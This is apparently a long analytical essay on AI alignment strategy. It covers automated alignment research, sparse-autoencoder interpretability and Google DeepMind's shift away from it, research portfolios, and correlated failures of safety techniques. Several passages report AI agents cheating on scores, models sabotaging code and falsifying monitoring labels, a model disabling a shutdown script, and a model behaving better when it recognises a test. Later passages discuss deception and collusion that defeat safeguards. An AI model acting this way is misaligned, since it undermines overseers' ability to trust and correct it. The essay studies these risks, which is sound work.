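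The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But their judgement was poor. They dropped promising ideas after small, inconclusive tests, and one planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats but didn't change the design. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

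The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Still, the results suggest that agents can do most of the engineering in Leike's division of the work but not yet the harder part. They are also mildly encouraging about whether people can check AI research, since the experts easily recognised bad research.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI agents will produce alignment research that looks good but is wrong. Many alignment tasks, such as deciding what a model's honesty in tests implies about its honesty in use, have no clear standard of success, and human judgement of them is systematically unreliable. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Reviewers might then discover an error only after a dangerous system has been deployed.

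Combining good studies can also lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same untested theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one study, which leaves the chance at about 33%.

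Carlsmith is more hopeful because people can check much of alignment research by experiment or formal proof. He would automate that research first and use the results to develop better ways of checking the rest. That order seems right, but it works only if nobody has to rely on the hard-to-check research before those methods are ready.

### Whether the plan is circular

Filan put a version of the circularity objection to Leike. To be useful, an AI system that helps with alignment research must be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. A system with those abilities could already be dangerous. If developers can align it and verify that they have succeeded, it is hard to see what problem is left for it to solve. If they can't, they have no reason to trust its research, which may include the evidence that its successor is safe.

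Leike answered that the first helper only has to be trustworthy on a narrow range of research tasks, not solve the whole problem. Developers can divide these tasks into small pieces that require no long-term goals. The model can then help align a slightly better version of itself. Leike would also measure whether a model can deceive people or copy itself out of the company's control, and compare this with how useful it is for research. He said it is an empirical question which of these abilities comes first.

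This reply shows that the plan is not circular in principle. Aligning a limited helper is a different problem from aligning a superintelligence, and solving the easier problem may help with the harder one. There is still a risk of error at each step.

Replacing one large leap in ability with many small steps is much safer only if checking for alignment failures becomes disproportionately easier as the steps shrink. Suppose one leap has a 40% chance of an alignment failure that nobody notices, and developers replace it with ten steps, each a tenth of the size. If the risk of a step is proportional to its size, each step has a 4% risk and the total is about 34%. If the risk falls with the square of the size, each step has a 0.4% risk and the total is about 4%. But if each step has a 5% risk whatever its size, perhaps because reviewers keep missing the same kind of mistake, the total is about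 40% again.

Chen and colleagues tried one such step by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model 2 points higher on Epoch's capabilities index. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on automated alignment audits, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. This was a very small step, because 2 points is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate and is well within the index's margin of error. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand.

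Researchers have done less testing of whether the AI helpers are safe. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and it may share the agents' blind spots. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of leading models sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Case studies don't show how often this happens, but they are enough reason not to assume that current helpers are safe.

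### Computing power and time in 2026

OpenAI returned to the idea with a broader aim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work.

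This doesn't mean research was going four times as fast. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. These figures fit the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, but they come from the company selling the agents, and they cover AI research in general, so they don't show how much alignment research has sped up.

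OpenAI says it can't assume that safety will keep pace with capabilities. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A slowdown would be a shaping action for the fourth assumption. Chen and colleagues give another reason to worry about time. Their experiments took half an hour each, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than abilities that are quick to test.

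A slowdown wouldn't necessarily free computing power for alignment. When OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model in August, the computing power used for training experiments with Astra fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI doesn't report how much of this went to alignment.

OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about eight months after its Superalignment team had hoped to finish its work using one.

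### Drexler's options

In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues for thinking as a participant, who works backwards from success to what it requires, rather than as a spectator, who estimates its odds. He thinks nothing else matters if nobody can steer superintelligence, so participants should plan for futures in which people can steer it, and may assume its help with other problems. For example, a superintelligence could exploit any flaw in the world's software, but a steerable one could help people prove that software has no such flaws.

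The argument corrects a mistake in estimating the odds, which is another case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there is a 25% chance that superintelligence will be steerable, and that secure software is 80% likely if it is and impossible if it isn't. Secure software then has a 20% chance overall. Because it can only happen if superintelligence is steerable, the chance of getting both is also 20%. Someone who multiplies 25% by 20% is treating the two as independent and will wrongly conclude that the chance of both is 5%.

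But Drexler also conditions on an assumption, and choices may still matter in the futures he leaves out. For example, if a treaty could prevent anyone from building superintelligence, people could survive without learning to steer it. Planners still need rough odds to divide money between promising options.

Drexler's reasoning doesn't support the first step of automated alignment research either. A planner who assumes that superintelligence is steerable can count on its help with software, but not with making superintelligence steerable, because that help depends on it already being steerable. The first AI system used for alignment research therefore has to be safe without such help.

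### Whether AI researchers make theory more valuable

Human theorists may not finish in time, but AI systems could work on the problems they leave unsolved. Carlsmith's distinction suggests that a precise mathematical conjecture, such as ARC's claim about explanations for circuits, is easier to hand over than a vague question about what a goal is, because people can check a proof they could not have found themselves. Leike hoped that AI systems doing research might eventually produce learning methods with theoretical guarantees. Bowkis and colleagues list open problems that theory could help with, including how to predict whether training on easy tasks will carry over to hard ones.

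In the earlier example, foundational work is worth 2 points because it has a 20% chance of producing a theory worth 10. Suppose a working helper would raise that chance to 50%. Foundational work is then worth 5 points if the helper works and 2 if it doesn't, and the focused plan's break-even probability rises from 20% to about 29%. A working helper could instead reduce the value of foundational work by quickly redoing everything that theorists had done. If it reduced that value to half a point, the break-even probability would fall to about 17%.

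The experiments don't settle which is more likely. Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, while Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different direction helped a lot. Both studies gave the agents a score to improve. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without merely exploiting them. If they are right, theorists who can say exactly what an evaluation should measure would become more valuable, while AI might be able to do much of the work of those who mainly prove results from settled definitions.

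## Interpretability research and its change of course

Developers could also judge an AI system by looking inside it, instead of only checking its work. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and its mechanistic branch tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. The field's most ambitious plan depends on a fairly clear assumption. In 2025 one leading team tested a tool that the plan relied on, got disappointing results and changed course.

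### The ambitious aim

Ambitious interpretability researchers want to understand a network well enough to find a dangerous goal in it, even if the model behaves perfectly. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* gives the usual reasoning, which is that a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. The essay argues that interpretability has deep problems of its own, and so rejects the conclusion that people must rely on it.

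In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the aim of interpretability research to an MRI scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. This aim assumes that networks break down into parts people can understand, and that people can find enough of them.

Early work on image recognition was encouraging because researchers found single neurons that responded to cars or to wheels, and saw that the car neuron detected wheels below the car. In language models, however, most neurons responded to several unrelated concepts. This is explained by superposition, which means that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes long-term hopes for the field and presents superposition as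 the first obstacle to remove.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to undo superposition.

1. Researchers run the model on a lot of text and record its activations, the numbers at one point in the network, for each word or part of a word.
2. The SAE's encoder converts each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents. Google DeepMind has trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents.
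3. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations. Each latent has a fixed pattern, and the decoder multiplies each pattern by its latent's value and adds up the results.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following total small, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

   error in rebuilding the activations + λ × number of latents that aren't zero

5. Researchers, or another language model, read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and write a label for it. They test the label by seeing how well it predicts the latent's activity on new text.

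Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons read (−1, 1.74), latents of 0, 2 and 0 rebuild this exactly. So do latents of 1, 3 and 1, because the three patterns add up to zero. The penalty pushes the SAE toward the first answer, which uses one concept instead of three. This is the right answer only if the model tends to use few concepts at a time, which is another assumption.

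Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3% at most.

### Google DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already let researchers do something that simpler methods couldn't.

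The task was to detect harmful user requests. The team used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for testing on similar data. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and contained unfamiliar tricks, including harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected SAEs to do best on these, because a detector built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data.

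The simple baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations using weights learned from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They also trained probes on activations reconstructed by an SAE to check whether the SAE had lost anything important.

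| | Training data | Similar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Performance lost with the original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Performance lost with an SAE adapted to chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar data, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Adapting the SAE to chat data closed only about half the gap. Judging by the losses in the table, one reason may be that the SAE discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar data but was much more important elsewhere.

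SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising in this group's research, then lost their advantage once the researchers had found a strong alternative.

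### What the team concluded

Google DeepMind deprioritised fundamental SAE research and moved people to other work. Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening but did not think it justified this decision by itself. They also relied on negative results from three other projects, which dealt with detecting concepts, removing knowledge from models and steering model behaviour. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

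The extra projects mattered because several failures are stronger evidence than one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with even odds that SAEs are a big advance, and that a big advance would succeed in 60% of such tests and a minor tool in 20%. One failure lowers the probability of a big advance to 33%, while four independent failures lower it to about 6%. The real failures weren't independent, since the projects tested similar tools and two of them shared authors, so the true drop should be smaller.

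The test also didn't rule out that networks can be broken down into understandable parts. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one that these SAEs failed to learn. Smith and colleagues said they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They tested whether a tool was useful, which is easier to measure than whether the assumption behind it is true.

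*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, came closer to testing whether SAEs find the right parts by using artificial data in which the researchers had chosen the true concepts. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of these concepts, although the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Activations in real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts.

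### The pragmatic approach

In a September 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, Robert Wiblin summed up Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision for interpretability is "probably dead". That December the team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda also presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. Each project now needs a "North Star", which is a step that would help AGI go well, and a proxy task, which measures progress towards that step on today's models. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that confirms they have found something real.

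The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and SAEs did no better than this simple method. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but the Google DeepMind team thought this unlikely.

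The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. Another organisation later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so confusion doesn't explain every model's behaviour.

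The team bases its approach on the beliefs that making AGI go well is the priority and that research should pay off within about ten years. It thinks either belief justifies much of the approach. The approach also assumes that methods that work on today's models will work on dangerous ones. The team expects the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current models if they arrive soon. If they don't, it thinks studying the newest models is still a fairly robust strategy, because researchers can adapt as the models change.

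One commenter doubted that current models are similar enough to future systems and preferred to build models with the properties those systems might have. Anthropic has since done something like this with AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for investigators to find. The team also uses models of this kind, but mostly to test one narrow property at a time, because it worries that broader exploration would turn up quirks of the artificial model.

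### Replies from the ambitious side

A researcher at OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing in a personal capacity and not for the company's team. The reply compares simple methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Because nobody knows why the fix works, they can't predict when it will stop working. The reply argues that AGI will probably be very different from today's models, so researchers should want knowledge that still applies when the models change.

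Both sides therefore claim that their strategy is the robust one. The ambitious side hopes that an explanation will still hold when the models change, while the pragmatic side expects to keep replacing its methods.

The OpenAI researcher also argues that ambitious work gives researchers good feedback. For example, they can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanation and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter. In 2022 an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each. By 2025 OpenAI could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this by training new models to be easier to understand, and the method can't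 yet explain a leading model.

Commenters objected that full understanding is probably impossible because a model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. One added that if the aim is only to be more reliable than simple methods, it is unclear why anyone should call it ambitious. A supporter answered that an agenda is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. This standard is much weaker than the pragmatic team's two weeks, and it depends on the same assumptions about timelines and automated research as other plans.

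A critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* denied that researchers should choose work by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The critic thought agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were about the only parts of AI safety that were robustly good, since other work might do harm. Another commenter replied that almost any action can backfire, and that practical safety work reduces risk on average. If the critic wanted to avoid anything that might backfire, the two disagreed about decision theory, with the critic favoring something like maximin and the commenter favoring expected value.

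Interpretability may not be free of this danger. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing ways it has improved AI, such as better image classifiers and new network designs. Anyone worried about faster AI progress could see some of these improvements as drawbacks.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more practical criticism that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing. The pragmatic team accepts that proxy tasks can mislead, giving the example of a lie detector that flags only explicit admissions, and asks researchers to keep checking whether the task still tracks the real goal.

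### Anthropic's 2027 goal

Anthropic remained more hopeful. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

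Amodei was stating a goal rather than a forecast, so missing it wouldn't show that he was badly calibrated. It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the goal, because he didn't define "reliably" or "most". His evidence included an exercise in which several teams found a flaw that other staff had planted in a model, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the Google DeepMind team later noted that the investigators could search training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, and doubted that the same methods would work on a real case.

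In February 2026 Anthropic set a more modest target for October. It wanted interpretability to give its alignment assessments "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had high confidence in the other parts of its assessment plan but only moderate confidence in this one. On 19 October Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that interpretability evidence had appeared in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It then retired the broader goal that included this target while it considered which alignment goals work best.

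This is real progress, because a company now routinely uses interpretability when deciding whether a model is safe to release. It is still far from detecting most problems. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that interpretability can catch a problem that other tests missed, but one case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and Anthropic didn't report how many such problems interpretability had caught. Anthropic's October update also doesn't mention the 2027 goal. The company thinks it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, years before Amodei's dates for a true MRI.

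### A readable part of the model

The assumption that people can understand a model's parts may hold for only some of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) reported a new way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how each internal activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts.

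The concepts it finds form what the researchers call the J-space. Once "France" is active there, for example, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities between the J-space and the system that they think makes information consciously available in people.

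If a model had to use the J-space to plan something harmful, researchers could monitor that small part of the network and ignore most of the rest. But most of a model's processing, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, happens outside the J-space, and nobody has shown that every dangerous tendency would appear inside it.

### Written reasoning as an assumption

Reading Gemini's reasoning explained the shutdown test only because the text was readable and reflected what drove the model's behaviour. Text can meet the first condition without meeting the second, and *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable explanation of what happens inside it. In July 2025 a group of researchers called the chance to monitor models in this way a fragile opportunity, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that this opportunity had weakened in GPT-6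 Astra. Developers can act to protect the assumption that models' reasoning is readable and faithful. Anthropic, for example, has changed its training to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor, which Assumption-Based Planning calls a shaping action. If the assumption fails anyway, several safety techniques will weaken at once.

### What kept its value

When Google DeepMind lost confidence in SAEs, work on making them reconstruct activations more accurately lost the most value. The team's experience with model internals remained useful, as did linear probes, which can monitor models with little compute. SAEs were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers found latents that seemed to indicate whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. They could change these latents to make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know.

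These uses survived because they rely on weaker assumptions. A linear probe needs only one concept to have a recognisable pattern, and an exploratory tool can miss most concepts and still find an important one. In the earlier example, if the focused plan still left tools and skills worth 1 point when its assumption failed, its break-even probability would fall from 20% to about 11%. A planner comparing two assumption-dependent plans should therefore consider what useful work each would leave if its assumption failed.

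The decisive test used only a small model and fewer than 9,000 prompts, although it also needed good SAEs, which took a lot of work to build. The team ran it late, after spending much of 2024 on SAEs, and thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks from the start. For the first six months or so, the team improved its technical scores without learning much about whether SAEs would be useful.

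Suppose an agenda takes 36 months and has a 70% chance of failing, and a test would catch 80% of failures. Running the test after six months saves about 17 months of work on average, while running it after 18 months saves about 10. If the test also rejects 20% of good agendas, the chance of abandoning one that would have worked is 6%. This mistake is more likely with an early test if the tools are still crude.

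Google DeepMind limited the harm from such a mistake by keeping SAEs as a tool. It also said it would return to studying them if there were a particularly important and tractable research direction or significant progress on their main flaws.

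## Spreading research across assumptions, and failures that techniques share

When Google DeepMind moved its researchers away from sparse autoencoders, other groups could keep working on them. Because researchers in a field can choose different projects, they don't have to agree on which assumptions are true.

Victoria Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that different AI safety teams should work under different assumptions, because nobody knew what designs, algorithms or objectives advanced AI would have. Some of the research would turn out to be useless, but it would be more likely that at least some teams were right.

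Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described several ways in which researchers' assumptions differed:

- How similar future AI will be to current systems. Researchers who expect a close resemblance tend to experiment on current systems, while those who don't are more likely to derive safety properties from first principles.
- How abstractly to approach a problem. To give an AI system human values, for example, designers could write down specific ethical rules or look for a general procedure that works out what people value.
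- Whether to define a concept directly or have the system learn it from human feedback.
- Whether it is safer to build one unified agent or many separately trained parts, some of which could check the others.

In 2017 she saw gaps in the research, since hardly anyone except Drexler was studying the safety of modular systems and few people assumed that future AI would be only moderately similar to current AI. She also defended MIRI's controversial research because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. By that reasoning, the remaining agent foundations researchers became more valuable when MIRI's team left in 2024.

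In her view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the reasonable assumptions. This criterion does not determine how much effort each assumption deserves.

### Diminishing returns

In the earlier example of the focused plan and foundational research, half the money bought half the gain, so a planner who maximised expected value put everything into one project. In practice, the first researchers on a project can choose the most promising problems, and later ones may add less. Suppose the gain grows with the square root of effort, so that a quarter of the budget buys half of the full gain. If A has probability p and the focused plan gets a share x of the budget, then

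expected gain = 10p√x + 2√(1 − x)

At the best split, a little extra money would add the same expected gain to either project. This happens when 5p/√x equals 1/√(1 − x), which gives

best share for the focused plan = 25p² / (1 + 25p²)

| Probability of A | Best share for the focused plan | Expected gain from the best mix | Expected gain from the better single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.2 | 2 |
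| 20% | 50% | 2.8 | 2 |
| 40% | 80% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 70% | 92% | 7.3 | 7 |

Minimax regret also favoured a mixed budget, but it didn't use the probability of A. Here the planner uses that probability and chooses a mix because it has the highest expected gain, not out of caution. The advantage is largest at the old break-even probability of 20%, where a mix gains about 40% more than either project alone, and is much smaller when A is very likely.

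Moderate errors in estimating p also matter less. A planner who thinks A is 70% likely when the true probability is 40% spends 92% of the budget on the focused plan instead of 80%, and loses less than 0.1 points.

### Joining a field that already leans one way

A new researcher can't decide how the whole field divides its effort, so they should ask where a little more effort would add the most. Suppose A is 40% likely but the focused plan already gets 95% of the field's effort. The next unit of effort would then add more than twice as much expected gain in foundational research as in the focused plan, even though the focused plan as a whole is better.

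The newcomer's break-even probability therefore depends on how others divide their effort. If the focused plan has 20% of the effort, the newcomer should join it if A is more than 10% likely. If it has half, the threshold is 20%, and if it has 95%, the threshold is about 87%. Two newcomers who put the probability of A at 30% and 80% would disagree about the ideal budget, but both should choose foundational research if the focused plan already has 95% of the effort.

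This gives some support to MIRI's 2022 complaint that nearly the whole field was relying on convenient assumptions. If MIRI was right about how researchers were spending their time, even someone who doesn't share its pessimism could agree that more of them should try other approaches. But counting teams by agenda can make an assumption look much more neglected than it is, because ten teams with differently named agendas may all assume that future AI will resemble today's models.

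### Reasons to concentrate

The square root is an assumption, and some research may have increasing returns instead. If a project achieves little until it has enough people and equipment, the gain might grow with the square of effort, so that half the budget buys only a quarter of the full gain. When A is 20% likely, an even split then has an expected gain of 1 point, while spending the whole budget on either project has an expected gain of 2. A field spread over many small teams could end up with none large enough to finish anything.

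Diminishing returns don't justify equal shares either. If A is only 1% likely, the best share for the focused plan is about a quarter of 1%. The word "reasonable" therefore matters in Krakovna's standard, since people can invent any number of assumptions that nobody is exploring. She also cared about the quality of each project, and liked the idea of funders filtering proposals for quality, then choosing by lottery among those that pass.

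Researchers also differ in what they are good at. In the field where 95% of effort goes to the focused plan and A is 40% likely, someone who would be three times as productive on that plan as on the neglected project should still join it, because the neglected project's advantage is only slightly more than twofold.

Finally, a field can try its assumptions one after another. This works well if a test is quick and people can easily move to other work. It works badly if the alternative is a theory that takes ten years to develop, because the field may not discover that it needs the theory until it is too late to start.

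### What correlation does to safeguards

A portfolio of research projects offers little protection if they all fail for the same reason, and the same is true of safeguards on a single AI system. In Krakovna's example of useful overlap, designers could tell a system directly to keep the air breathable and also train it to avoid harm in general, so that two separate parts of its instructions rule out air pollution. Engineers call this kind of redundant protection defence in depth. Nuclear plants, for instance, have surveillance systems and emergency plans in case normal operation fails.

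*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this approach depends on failures being independent. Suppose an AI system has ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, a catastrophe happens in one in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, it happens in 10% of cases, and nine of the ten add no protection.

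Partial correlation is almost as bad. Suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that makes all ten fail together. That cause then has a 5% chance of occurring. All ten hardly ever fail at once for other reasons, so the total risk is about 5%, or 500 million times the risk with independent safeguards.

Two safeguards of the same kind reduce the risk to 5.3%, and the other eight reduce it only to 5%. Adding a safeguard that fails half the time but isn't affected by the common cause would cut the risk to 2.5%. Dung and Mai therefore say researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more frequently.

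A capable AI system might also cause the techniques to fail together. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of overlapping techniques, accepts that a powerful misaligned system might break all of them at once, but argues that the system wouldn't know exactly which protections people had in place. This is a reason to keep some protections secret, but it only partly answers the problem, because developers publish many of their methods and a model may have learned about them in training.

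### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques to see which are likely to fail together. Three are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does some or all of the rating, using principles written by people. The third is weak-to-strong generalisation, the method from OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-4.

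The other four are less widely used:

- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern for a concept such as honesty in a model's activations, then strengthen or weaken it. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers. Developers train a stronger AI on the combined result and repeat the process.
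- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a system that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own.

The seven failure modes are conditions in which a technique has a more than negligible chance of failing:

- Cost: developers don't use the technique because it is expensive or makes their AI less capable.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
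- Deception: early in its development, a model acquires a strong tendency to pretend to share people's goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another work together against people.
- Narrow training: a model trained on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in many other ways.
- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model that learned to behave well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

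In the table, "yes" means that the technique has the failure mode.

| | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
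| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that take few resources to apply share five failure modes, and two of them also share a sixth, collusion. RLHF avoids collusion only because its ratings come from people. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the techniques' common training process and to the assumption that good work is easier to recognise than to produce.

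Debate might reveal a deceptive model, because its opponent has an incentive to expose it. But the debaters could eventually become so much more capable than the judge that the judge can't follow their arguments. Representation engineering acts on a model's internal patterns, so it doesn't depend on a judge following the model's reasoning. However, a model that became deceptive early enough in training might still learn to fool this technique.

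### What Dung and Mai recommend

Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the three cheap techniques alone is very risky. They want much more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because bad generalisation is the only failure mode in the table that clearly affects both. Leading AI companies are well placed to do this work, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice in a highly capable system. Dung and Mai also consider generalisation one of the most pressing subjects in the field, because six of the seven techniques are vulnerable when it goes wrong.

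They think Scientist AI and iterated amplification are promising but too costly for companies that fear falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects pursue them. They prefer Scientist AI because people wouldn't have to break every task into smaller ones. They also recommend political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety and to influence the pace of AI development. If the failures of safety techniques turn out to be highly correlated, developers should proceed more cautiously.

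Some techniques could also be useful as backups. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from having another training method ready to make such resistance less likely.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings are Dung and Mai's judgments, based on argument and earlier research. They call the analysis exploratory and ran no experiments to test whether the techniques fail together. The table is also inconsistent with their text in places. They rate the effect of extreme capability on Scientist AI as unclear in the table, but conclude in the text that it is a failure mode, because even a system without goals might manipulate people. They rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in the table, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both. They also write in their discussion that representation engineering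 is vulnerable only to deception, although they earlier called bad generalisation one of its key weaknesses.

These differences affect the recommendations. If we follow the detailed text, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and representation engineering has as few failure modes as Scientist AI. The finding about the three techniques that need few resources is more reliable, since it is the same in the table and the text.

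A shared failure mode also doesn't mean that techniques are likely to fail together. Suppose some condition has a 10% chance of occurring. If ten techniques are certain to fail when it occurs, there is a 10% chance that all ten will fail because of it. If each instead has a 50% chance of failing when it occurs, independently of the others, all ten fail about once in 10,000 cases. Both groups would get the same answers in the table. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to create the condition on purpose, for instance by training a deceptive model, and count how many safeguards failed.

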